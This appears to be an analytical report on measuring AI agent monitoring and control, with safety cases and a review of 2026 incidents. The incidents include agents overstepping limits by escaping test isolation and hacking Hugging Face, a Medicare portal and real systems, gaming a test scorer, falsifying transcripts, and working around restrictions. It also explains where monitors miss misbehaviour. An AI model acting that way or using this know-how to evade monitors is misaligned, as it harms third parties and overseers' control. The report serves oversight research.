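The 98% applies only if the agent keeps trying after the company stops an attempt. If the company instead suspends the agent the first time it stops an attempt, the probability of harm falls to 54.4%, which is the chance that the first attempt gets through. An agent that keeps trying until the company suspends it would succeed about 1.2 times on average.

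To have a 95% chance of stopping all five attempts, the company would need about a 99% chance of stopping each one. If coverage, recall and timeliness were equal, each would have to be about 99.7%. Few monitors or teams of reviewers are likely to perform that well, which is a good reason to remove the agent's access to anything that could cause irreversible harm.

The calculation also treats the attempts as independent, but five attempts by the same model may be similar. Suppose the monitor's 80% recall means that it always detects four kinds of misbehaviour out of five and never detects the fifth. If the agent repeats one kind, the chance of stopping at least one of its five attempts falls from 95% to about 79%, and more attempts could never raise it above 80%. The chance that at least one gets through hardly changes, at about 95%, so the independence assumption matters most for the more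 reassuring figure.

### When the average is misleading

Published coverage is the share of all agent activity that the monitor sees, but the formula requires the share of harmful actions that it sees. The two are equal only if harmful actions are equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity.

An agent that chose where to act could confine its misbehaviour to the unmonitored 5% of activity. Misbehaviour can also concentrate there without the agent choosing it. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's small monitoring gap was mainly in non-standard setups, where an overeager agent may well meet more obstacles. If harmful actions are ten times as common, relative to the amount of activity, in the unmonitored 5% as elsewhere, the monitor sees only about 66% of them, and the chance of stopping one drops from 46% to 31%.

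An average can also be misleading for timeliness. A company might act in time on 90% of the flags raised during the day and 15% of those raised at night. If 40% of flags arrive at night, it acts in time on 60% of flags overall. But for a job that the agent runs only at night, the chance of stopping a harmful action is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.15, or about 11%.

Choosing at random which sessions to monitor removes part of the problem, because neither the agent nor an accident of system design determines what goes unseen. Phuong and colleagues calculate that if a company monitors a random 25% of activity, it has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one of 16 attempts. If the monitor flags only 80% of the attempts it sees, it would take 21 attempts to have the same chance of at least one flag. Random monitoring at this rate is a reasonable way to learn whether a model has a habit of misbehaving, but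 a poor way to prevent a single harmful action, since three-quarters of such actions would go unseen.

A company should therefore calculate the chance of stopping the agent separately for each serious outcome, using monitoring coverage of the system involved and response times for the hours when the agent works there. The company-wide average is useful mainly for seeing whether monitoring is improving.

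### Adding a second monitor

If one monitor misses 20% of harmful actions, adding a second with the same miss rate would reduce the share missed to 4% (0.20 × 0.20), provided that their misses are independent and either one can raise a flag. Recall would rise from 80% to 96%, and the chance of stopping a harmful action in the example would rise from 46% to 55%.

If both monitors have the same blind spot, they may miss exactly the same actions. The second one then adds nothing and the joint miss rate remains 20%. Most real pairs probably fall in between:

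| Share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses | Joint miss rate | Chance of stopping a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 4% | 55% |
| 50% | 10% | 51% |
| 100% (same blind spot) | 20% | 46% |

Shared blind spots are plausible because companies may build both monitors from similar models, train them on the same examples or give them the same incomplete logs. Phuong and colleagues note that using a monitor from a different model family could reduce the risk that it colludes with the agent, but that would not help if neither monitor received the logs.

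The company has to run both monitors on the same staged actions and count the ones that neither flags, because testing the monitors separately does not show how often they miss the same action. If each monitor misses 20 out of 100 actions and their misses are independent, both should miss about four of the same actions. If the company finds 15, the second monitor caught only five of the 20 actions that the first one missed, and the joint miss rate to use in the formula is 15%.

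Adding a layer can lower recall if a case must pass every layer to reach a person, because each layer may discard genuine cases. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: probes of the model's internal activity, an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. If four layers filtered cases in sequence and each passed on 95% of the genuine cases it received, together they would pass on about 81%. The company should therefore measure recall by counting how many staged actions reach the human reviewer's queue, because the first layer's 95% would overstate the recall of the whole system.

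Filters are still worth having, because without them the reviewers may receive far more flags than they can read.

### False alarms and the reviewers' week

Suppose the company's agents complete a million monitored sessions in a week, and ten of those sessions contain serious misbehaviour. The monitor flags 80% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It raises 8 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one flag in 126 is genuine.

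When misbehaviour is rare, even a very accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor would wrongly flag almost 1,000 of the nearly one million innocent sessions.

How many flags the company can examine depends on how much time its reviewers have. If a flag takes 10 minutes to examine, the week's 1,008 flags require 168 hours, so one person would have to work day and night all week, and the queue would still grow whenever several flags arrived together. Two reviewers who each spend six hours a day on flags, five days a week, can read 360. If they choose at random, they will read about three of the eight true flags and leave the other five unread.

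False alarms enter the formula through timeliness, which they reduce by lengthening the queue. They don't change coverage or recall. A company that measures timeliness in a quiet week, or in a drill with a single flag, will overestimate it.

A less sensitive monitor can be the better choice. Suppose a stricter setting lowers recall to 60% but also cuts false alarms by nine-tenths:

| | Sensitive setting | Stricter setting |
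|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| True flags in a week | 8 | 6 |
| False flags in a week | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| Flags the two reviewers can read | 360 | All 106 |
| True flags they can expect to read | About 3 | 6 |

With the stricter setting, the reviewers read twice as many true flags, although the monitor raises fewer of them. The company could also keep the sensitive setting and rank the flags by severity, which would work well if the ranking is accurate. Phuong and colleagues recommend sending each alert to the person using the agent as well as to the control team. That person often knows immediately whether the agent had permission, but may be lenient if they badly want the task finished.

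The company also has to define a false alarm before it counts any. When the goal is to stop harm, a flag is correct if the agent did something the company would have wanted to stop. If the company also required malicious intent, it would count an overeager agent's deletion of customer records as a false alarm.

Confirmed flags also give a rough estimate of total misbehaviour, including what the monitor missed. The company divides the number of confirmed cases by coverage and recall. With full coverage and 80% recall, eight confirmed cases imply about ten in total. If recall is really 40%, the total is about 20, so the estimate depends on how accurately the test measured recall.

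### What sixty trials can establish

Companies estimate recall from a limited number of trials. If a monitor flags all 60 of the unauthorised changes that testers stage, its measured recall is 100%. However, a monitor that misses 5% of them on average would still have about a 4.6% chance of catching all 60 (0.95^60). At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore rules out miss rates above about 5%, but not lower ones.

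If a test has no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about three divided by the number of trials. The company therefore needs about 300 trials without a miss to rule out a miss rate above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%. A single miss in 60 trials raises the limit from about 5% to about 8%.

The uncertainty carries over into the overall estimate. If the 80% recall in the example came from 48 catches in 60 trials, the true figure could plausibly be between 68% and 88%. The chance of stopping a harmful action would then be between 39% and 50%, even if the company knew coverage and timeliness exactly. Writing it as 45.6% makes it look more precise than it is.

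Trials also have to differ from one another. Testers might produce 60 trials by making ten small variations on each of six scenarios. If the monitor treats every version of a scenario alike, the company has in effect run only six trials, and catching all six is compatible with a miss rate of up to 39%.

However many trials the company runs, the result applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour it tested. OpenAI tested the new monitoring for its long-running model by replaying "a small set" of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The comparison is good evidence of an improvement because it uses real failures, but it is weak evidence of how much misbehaviour the safeguards catch overall, since the set was small and contained only failures that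 somebody had already noticed. OpenAI's earlier finding that its monitor flagged every case its employees had reported has the same limitation, as employees are most likely to notice obvious misbehaviour.

Auditing unflagged sessions can uncover misbehaviour that nobody thought to stage, but it is unlikely to find rare failures. In the example, the monitor left almost a million sessions unflagged, two of which were bad. Auditors who read 1,000 of these at random would have about a 0.2% chance of finding at least one of the two. They would do better to concentrate on the systems where a miss would be most harmful, and to use staged actions to estimate recall. OpenAI lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming as its ways of evaluating its monitoring. Combining methods like this is sensible because each can find failures that the others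 would miss.

### From numbers to a decision

A company needs more than a precise estimate to decide whether to use an agent. A 46% chance of stopping a harmful action may be acceptable for an agent that corrects spelling in internal notes but not for one that changes customer records. The company also needs to state what it considers safe enough and why the evidence shows that the agent meets that standard. It can do this in a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties such an argument to the setting in which a company deploys the system, so a case for the spelling agent would not cover the one that changes customer records.

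For the coding agent, the company might decide to let wrong records reach customers at most once a year on average. Suppose it expects ten harmful changes a year, also an invented figure. If it stops 45.6% of them, between five and six will reach customers, so the case fails.

The company could hold every change until the monitor has reported and a reviewer has cleared any flag. Timeliness would rise to 100% if the hold worked and the reviewers made no mistakes. But with 95% coverage and 80% recall, the monitor would still miss between two and three wrong changes a year, and the company would release those when the hold ended. The company would have to improve the monitor as well, require human approval for every change to these records, or stop giving the agent access to them. Without the written standard, the company might have introduced the hold and considered the problem solved.

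In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

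OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, makes a firmer commitment. The company introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. According to 日本時事新聞, the review assesses both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard.

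A separate review at each stage matters because the same test result can support one decision and not the next. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use a model in their ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on other safeguards. A monitor that flagged 95% of staged misbehaviour in an isolated environment may catch a smaller share once the model has this access, so the company would have to measure the monitor's recall again.

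The commitment is stronger than a promise to "monitor" agents because it requires evidence for a decision that OpenAI could otherwise make without any. How much it constrains the company depends on the standard its argument must meet. OpenAI writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough, although its Safety Advisory Group may check the decision and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. An outside tester would want to know which result would have stopped a model from moving to the next stage.

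### The Nimrod objection

Safety cases have failed badly in an industry with much more experience of them. On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

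Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". He found that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Drawing up the safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise", he wrote in the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

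The objection applies to AI companies. A safety case can be an elaborate version of the checklist audits it is supposed to improve on, and it may be more dangerous because a long argument with numbers is more persuasive than a ticked checklist. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the Nimrod safety case gave a false sense of security and diverted resources from managing safety. A company whose agents have worked for a year without a serious incident will be tempted to assume they are safe anyway. It will also be under commercial pressure to finish the safety case before a release date.

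Haddon-Cave proposed that the armed forces keep making such arguments but call them "risk cases" and make them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. Errors would be easier to find in a shorter document written by people who know the system, but those people could still start with the conclusion and collect evidence for it.

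A more direct safeguard is for the company to write down, before running any tests, what result would show that each claim is false and what it will do if it gets that result. If nobody can think of such a result, the claim is too vague to support a decision.

The company with the coding agent could rewrite its case this way after introducing the hold. To keep wrong records from reaching customers more than once a year, it needs to stop at least nine of the ten harmful changes it expects each year. It could do so with full coverage of the records system, a monitor with at least 95% recall, and reviewers who stop at least 95% of the harmful changes the monitor flags (1.00 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90).

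| Claim | Test | Result that defeats the claim | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor sees everything the agent does in the records system | Compare the system's own logs with the monitor's | Any session missing from the monitor's logs | Suspend the agent's access to the system |
| The monitor flags at least 95% of harmful changes | Stage 300 varied changes | Nine or more misses | Require human approval for every change |
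| Reviewers stop at least 95% of flagged harmful changes | Mix 300 staged changes into the ordinary queue over several months | Reviewers clear nine or more | Require a second reviewer |
| No change takes effect before the hold ends | Try to release changes early, including during a system failure | One early release | Suspend the agent's access to the system |
| The case includes every way the agent could send customers wrong records | Ask outside testers to look for others | One that the case leaves out | Withdraw the case and repeat the analysis |

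The limit is nine because that is the smallest number of misses in 300 trials at which the company can no longer rule out a true miss rate above 5% at 95% confidence.

A company can still cheat or fool itself by setting a limit it knows it will meet, staging changes that any monitor would catch, or explaining away a bad result as a fault in the test. This would be harder if the company gave its limits and planned consequences to an outside evaluator before the tests began. The evaluator could then report whether the company kept to them, even if the details had to stay confidential.

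The last row of the table covers the failure that did most to make the Nimrod case worthless. A company can set a precise limit for every danger it has listed and still miss the one that matters. Outside testers may miss it too, as the independent adviser on the Nimrod did, so finding nothing is only limited evidence that the list is complete. But the company has agreed beforehand that if they find a danger the case omits, the case no longer holds, and the company can't defend it by citing the agent's good record.

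## Checking frameworks against the agent incidents of 2026

A real incident tests a framework without anyone planning it, so the company can't pick an easy scenario and the staff who respond don't know that anyone will study their decisions. Several incidents in 2026 were documented well enough to check which promised control applied, whether it was in place, what detected the agent's actions, who acted and how long they took. A fair test uses the controls in force on the day of the incident, because the companies rewrote many of their rules afterwards.

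### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It meant the agents to work in isolation, without internet access, but they got online and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concludes that the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

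OpenAI did not run its best monitors on these evaluations, although it used them to read models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The March figure of less than 0.1% of internal coding-agent traffic left unmonitored could be accurate without applying to a hacking evaluation. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement that it had also switched off the safeguards it applies to customers' use, to find out what the models could do without them.

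Even so, OpenAI had at least four warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent communicating with other agents and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handle the July incident do not learn how significant this is |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about unusual network activity | Responders trace it to the hacking evaluation; on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
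| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of an internal service that the agents had overloaded | Staff take the service offline, withdraw the agents' credentials and rebuild it; evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert about unusual use of credentials | Staff begin stopping the evaluation 5 hours and 34 minutes later |

The most revealing decision came on 27 June, when responders let the activity continue even though a control had detected the agents and the responders had correctly traced the activity to its source. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. The decision is easier to understand given that a hacking evaluation is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack. But this also means on-call staff can't judge the danger by how alarming the activity looks, so they need a written list of actions that are out of bounds even in a hacking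 test.

On 5 July the staff responded much more firmly, but they were fixing a security hole and did not know that agents had been working together for weeks. The agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. The alert was unrelated to Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection to the break-in there the next day, when it offered Hugging Face a list of exposed credentials and learned that the company had already replaced two of them. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.

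Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes how the company's own AI-assisted monitoring of its security data flagged the intrusion, although the company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. Most of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend cover had been a weakness.

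When the investigators at Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers. Few frameworks mention this problem. Any company that plans to investigate a misbehaving agent with AI could check for it in a drill by giving its tools some real attack data.

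### What METR could check

OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

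OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that most of them were trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. OpenAI should have stopped them in either case, but the correction is a reason to be careful with explanations that companies publish within days of an incident.

METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately read. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a separate set of logs. A tester should ask which records a monitor reads and whether the agent can change them.

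METR's investigation does not establish how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI limited METR to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own investigation, its planned fixes and the later compromise of its systems. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims, so OpenAI is the only source for the response times above. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable".

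OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR says no information important to its conclusions was redacted, except where its report notes otherwise. In a footnote, METR admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It says this worry affected some judgement calls while drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a proper investigation of causes would need the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data for earlier cases. The interviews would probably be the most useful of these for testing a framework. Transcripts can show what the agents did on 27 June, but only the people on call can explain why they let the evaluation continue.

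### The Medicare portal and the police tip

A misbehaving agent can also go unnoticed during much more ordinary work. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

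The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and there is no sign that any control detected the breach at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of past runs. The company then took 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. It emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody began to deal with the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

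Most escalation procedures end with someone senior inside the company. Here the company also had to reach the right person at an agency on the other side of the world, and the best route it had was a public inbox. A simple tabletop exercise could test this step. The facilitator names an outside organisation, and the players have to find someone there who can act on a warning that night.

Anthropic took about as long to deal with a smaller incident. It had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this from Anthropic on 7 October, two days before the company published its report on the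 case. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) relays TechCrunch's finding that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip.

It is unclear whether any promised control covered this task. Anthropic aimed to log all critical AI development activity, but a small model practising on web pages may not count as critical. According to the police site's own records, it had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so a control outside Anthropic limited the harm.

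In another case in the same October report, a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it was supposed to stop before that step. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it reported to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. IMDA prefers a technical block to an instruction for actions like submitting these forms. If the browser had blocked form submissions, the agent's persistence would have mattered much less.

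### Tests that involved two organisations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests other organisations' models, lost control of agents during one of its own tests in July. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system. A later review of 122 runs of one challenge found 10 in which an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

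In the most serious run, Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real software project (The Hacker News, *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing*, 2026). The project did not accept the code, and AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm. Unlike the ten-minute change in the coding-agent example, this attempt lasted long enough that someone checking the running sessions once a day would have had a chance to stop it.

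Responsibility was split between the developers and the institute. The safeguards in a developer's framework, however good, don't protect anyone once an outside tester turns them off, so the tester needs its own controls. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which a misunderstanding between Anthropic and one of its partners left a test environment connected to the internet. As a result, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. When two organisations share a test, the framework should specify which one must check the environment's isolation before the test starts.

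### Time to notice, stop and notify

| Incident | Unwanted action | Time until the organisation running the agent noticed | Stopping | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 8 days (19 July) | Hugging Face responded itself; OpenAI began stopping its agents 5 hours 34 minutes after its alert | OpenAI told Hugging Face after 9 days (20 July) |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | Up to 54 days (by 12 August) | No intervention reported | OpenAI emailed after 83 days (10 September) |
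| False police tip | 18 July | More than two months | No intervention reported | Anthropic told the police after 81 days (7 October) |
| AISI's test | July | Noticed on 28 July; the worst run lasted 34 hours | Not stated | AISI published a report 7 days after noticing (4 August) |

The times to notice and to notify run from the unwanted action, except in the AISI case. For the Hugging Face attack, the eight-day figure uses the starting point most favourable to OpenAI. Counting from the first unauthorised internet access that its staff saw, in late May, the delay was nearly two months.

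OpenAI and Anthropic found the Medicare breach and the false tip long after the agents had finished. A review of old logs can find misbehaviour that a live monitor missed, and can cover a huge number of runs. But in the formula from the previous section, it improves recall and not timeliness, unless the harm can still be reversed months later. A company that reports how many incidents it has detected should therefore say how many it detected while someone could still intervene.

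Frameworks need a separate target for notification delays, such as a promise to warn the owner of an affected system within a fixed number of hours. OpenAI notified Hugging Face within about a day of its alert, but notified Services Australia 29 days after recording the breach. The difference probably reflects how urgent each case looked. Services Australia's portal remained vulnerable during those 29 days, and another attacker could have found the same weakness. Reporting laws such as California's might not have helped, because their deadlines apply to reports to the state.

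### Isolation or detection

Security specialists and AI researchers disagree about the main lesson. Ross McKerchar, of the security firm Sophos, sees the Hugging Face case as mostly a containment failure and argues that the security basics of the past three decades still determine the outcome. On this view, the laboratories neglected precautions that any careful company would take.

The Anthropic incidents are the best evidence that ordinary security checks still matter. The models had a network connection that neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about, so they did not have to break out of a sealed environment (Virtualization Review, 2026). Checking for such a connection requires no advance in AI safety. At OpenAI, many research jobs shared one credential until staff removed it from new jobs in July. In its technical report, OpenAI now says that limited access, isolation and strong authentication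 are as vital as ever.

Others, such as Verma, think better isolation does not solve the harder problem of detecting a loss of control. The events at OpenAI support this view. The company had isolated its agents and tested the isolation, but the agents found flaws nobody had known about. When staff closed one way out, the agents found another within two days. If isolation sometimes fails against capable agents, the company has to detect those failures.

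Some agents also can't be isolated. The model that sent the false tip needed the open web for its assignment, and many agents that companies sell need it too. The framework has to limit what such agents may do online and rely on somebody noticing when they go too far.

Monitors have problems too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. A monitor that reads "this is only a simulation" might accept it as an innocent explanation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A company therefore can't find out how an agent will act by asking it about the rules.

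In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but in a later assessment it called Claude's actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. It had edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. A network error can explain how a model reached a real system, but not why the model continued after seeing signs that the system was real.

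McKerchar's explanation fits the start of most of these incidents better than poor detection does, but poor detection does more to explain why they lasted so long. Neither explains what happened on 27 June, when OpenAI had an alert and a correct diagnosis but its on-call staff chose not to stop the run. A test of only the isolation and the monitor would have missed that weakness, so a framework also needs drills and exercises in which a person has to make a decision.

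### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, according to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic announced in October that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

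A rule against live internet access is easier to test than most promises, because a tester can try to make a connection. But the rule also makes an evaluation less informative about how the agents will behave online, where many customers will use them.

Anthropic also built a control that acts before a person does. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models aggressively probing or escaping a test environment, or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If the classifier recognises the attempt, this removes the delay that was so damaging at OpenAI. It would not have helped with the false tip, because the model had permission to be on the web.

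OpenAI's new response rules can be tested against its four earlier warnings. In late May, a team saw something worrying, but the information did not reach the right leaders. The new escalation protocol is meant to cover concerns that employees notice as well as those that monitors flag, so a similar warning should be more likely to reach them.

OpenAI describes a rule that staff must pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The rule would have required a pause on 27 June, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. However, that alert came from a security tool, and OpenAI describes the rule in connection with the monitors that read models' reasoning. A tester should ask whether the rule also applies to alerts from security tools.

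The restart on 7 July is a harder case. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can approve a restart, but these will help only if that person knows the history. In July, the leaders in charge did not know what an internal team had seen in May.

The new rules would have made the clearest difference on 19 July. If staff had received the alert at 12:03 and paused the evaluation within an hour, they would have acted about 1 hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages do not respond.

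OpenAI's response to the September incident gives some reason for optimism. The monitor took at most 15 minutes and the whole response at most 168 minutes, a large improvement on eight days. The total is still well over the hour that the new rules would allow for a severe alert, so there is stronger evidence that the company's monitor got faster than that its decisions did.

OpenAI makes the stronger claim that its current monitor, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's recall for this kind of behaviour, so the monitor should do well on this case. An earlier page might still not have prevented the breach, because the June alert came two weeks before the breach and didn't stop it.

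### The limits of hindsight

Published incidents are poor evidence of how often controls work. A company has little reason to announce that a monitor caught an agent immediately and no harm resulted, but victims and journalists may force it to disclose a failure. The four incidents in the table can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the number of unreported successes is unknown.

The size of a review can be misleading too. Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three in which Claude had broken into real systems, about one in 47,000. Most of the models may never have tried anything, so this doesn't mean Anthropic's controls worked in the other runs. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the search also missed a batch of transcripts, which included a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic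 didn't find it until at least six months later. A company that announces the results of such a search should say how it checked that the records were complete.

Someone who knows the outcome will also judge the staff too harshly. The alert of 27 June stands out now because of what followed, but the people on call may have seen many others that week. A fairer test would mix that alert with 20 ordinary ones from the same month and give them to responders who don't know the case. If most of them would also have let the evaluation run, the company should blame the rules or information it gave its staff before it blames the staff.

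Test settings differ from normal use, which limits how far the incidents apply to customers' agents. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the hacking evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that its customers get. Anthropic thinks that the behaviour in its hacking tests is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. These points are reasonable for hacking tests but less reassuring about the Medicare portal and the police tip, because those agents had been asked to research spending and to practise using websites. A company also tests its least understood models internally with the fewest safeguards, so its framework has to work during internal testing too.

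The most serious limit is that a rule written after one incident may not cover the next. OpenAI's new monitoring requirement covers only models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a sensible response to the attack on Hugging Face because capable models carried it out. The same rule at Anthropic would not have covered Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, when it sent the false tip.

Companies can look for such gaps by writing the new rule from some of the incidents, then checking it against others they had set aside. For example, they could check a rule based on the Hugging Face attack against the Medicare breach, the police tip and AISI's test. There are too few cases to produce a reliable score, but one missed incident is enough to show that the rule is too narrow. Other companies' incidents would be especially useful because the rule's writers did not have them in mind.
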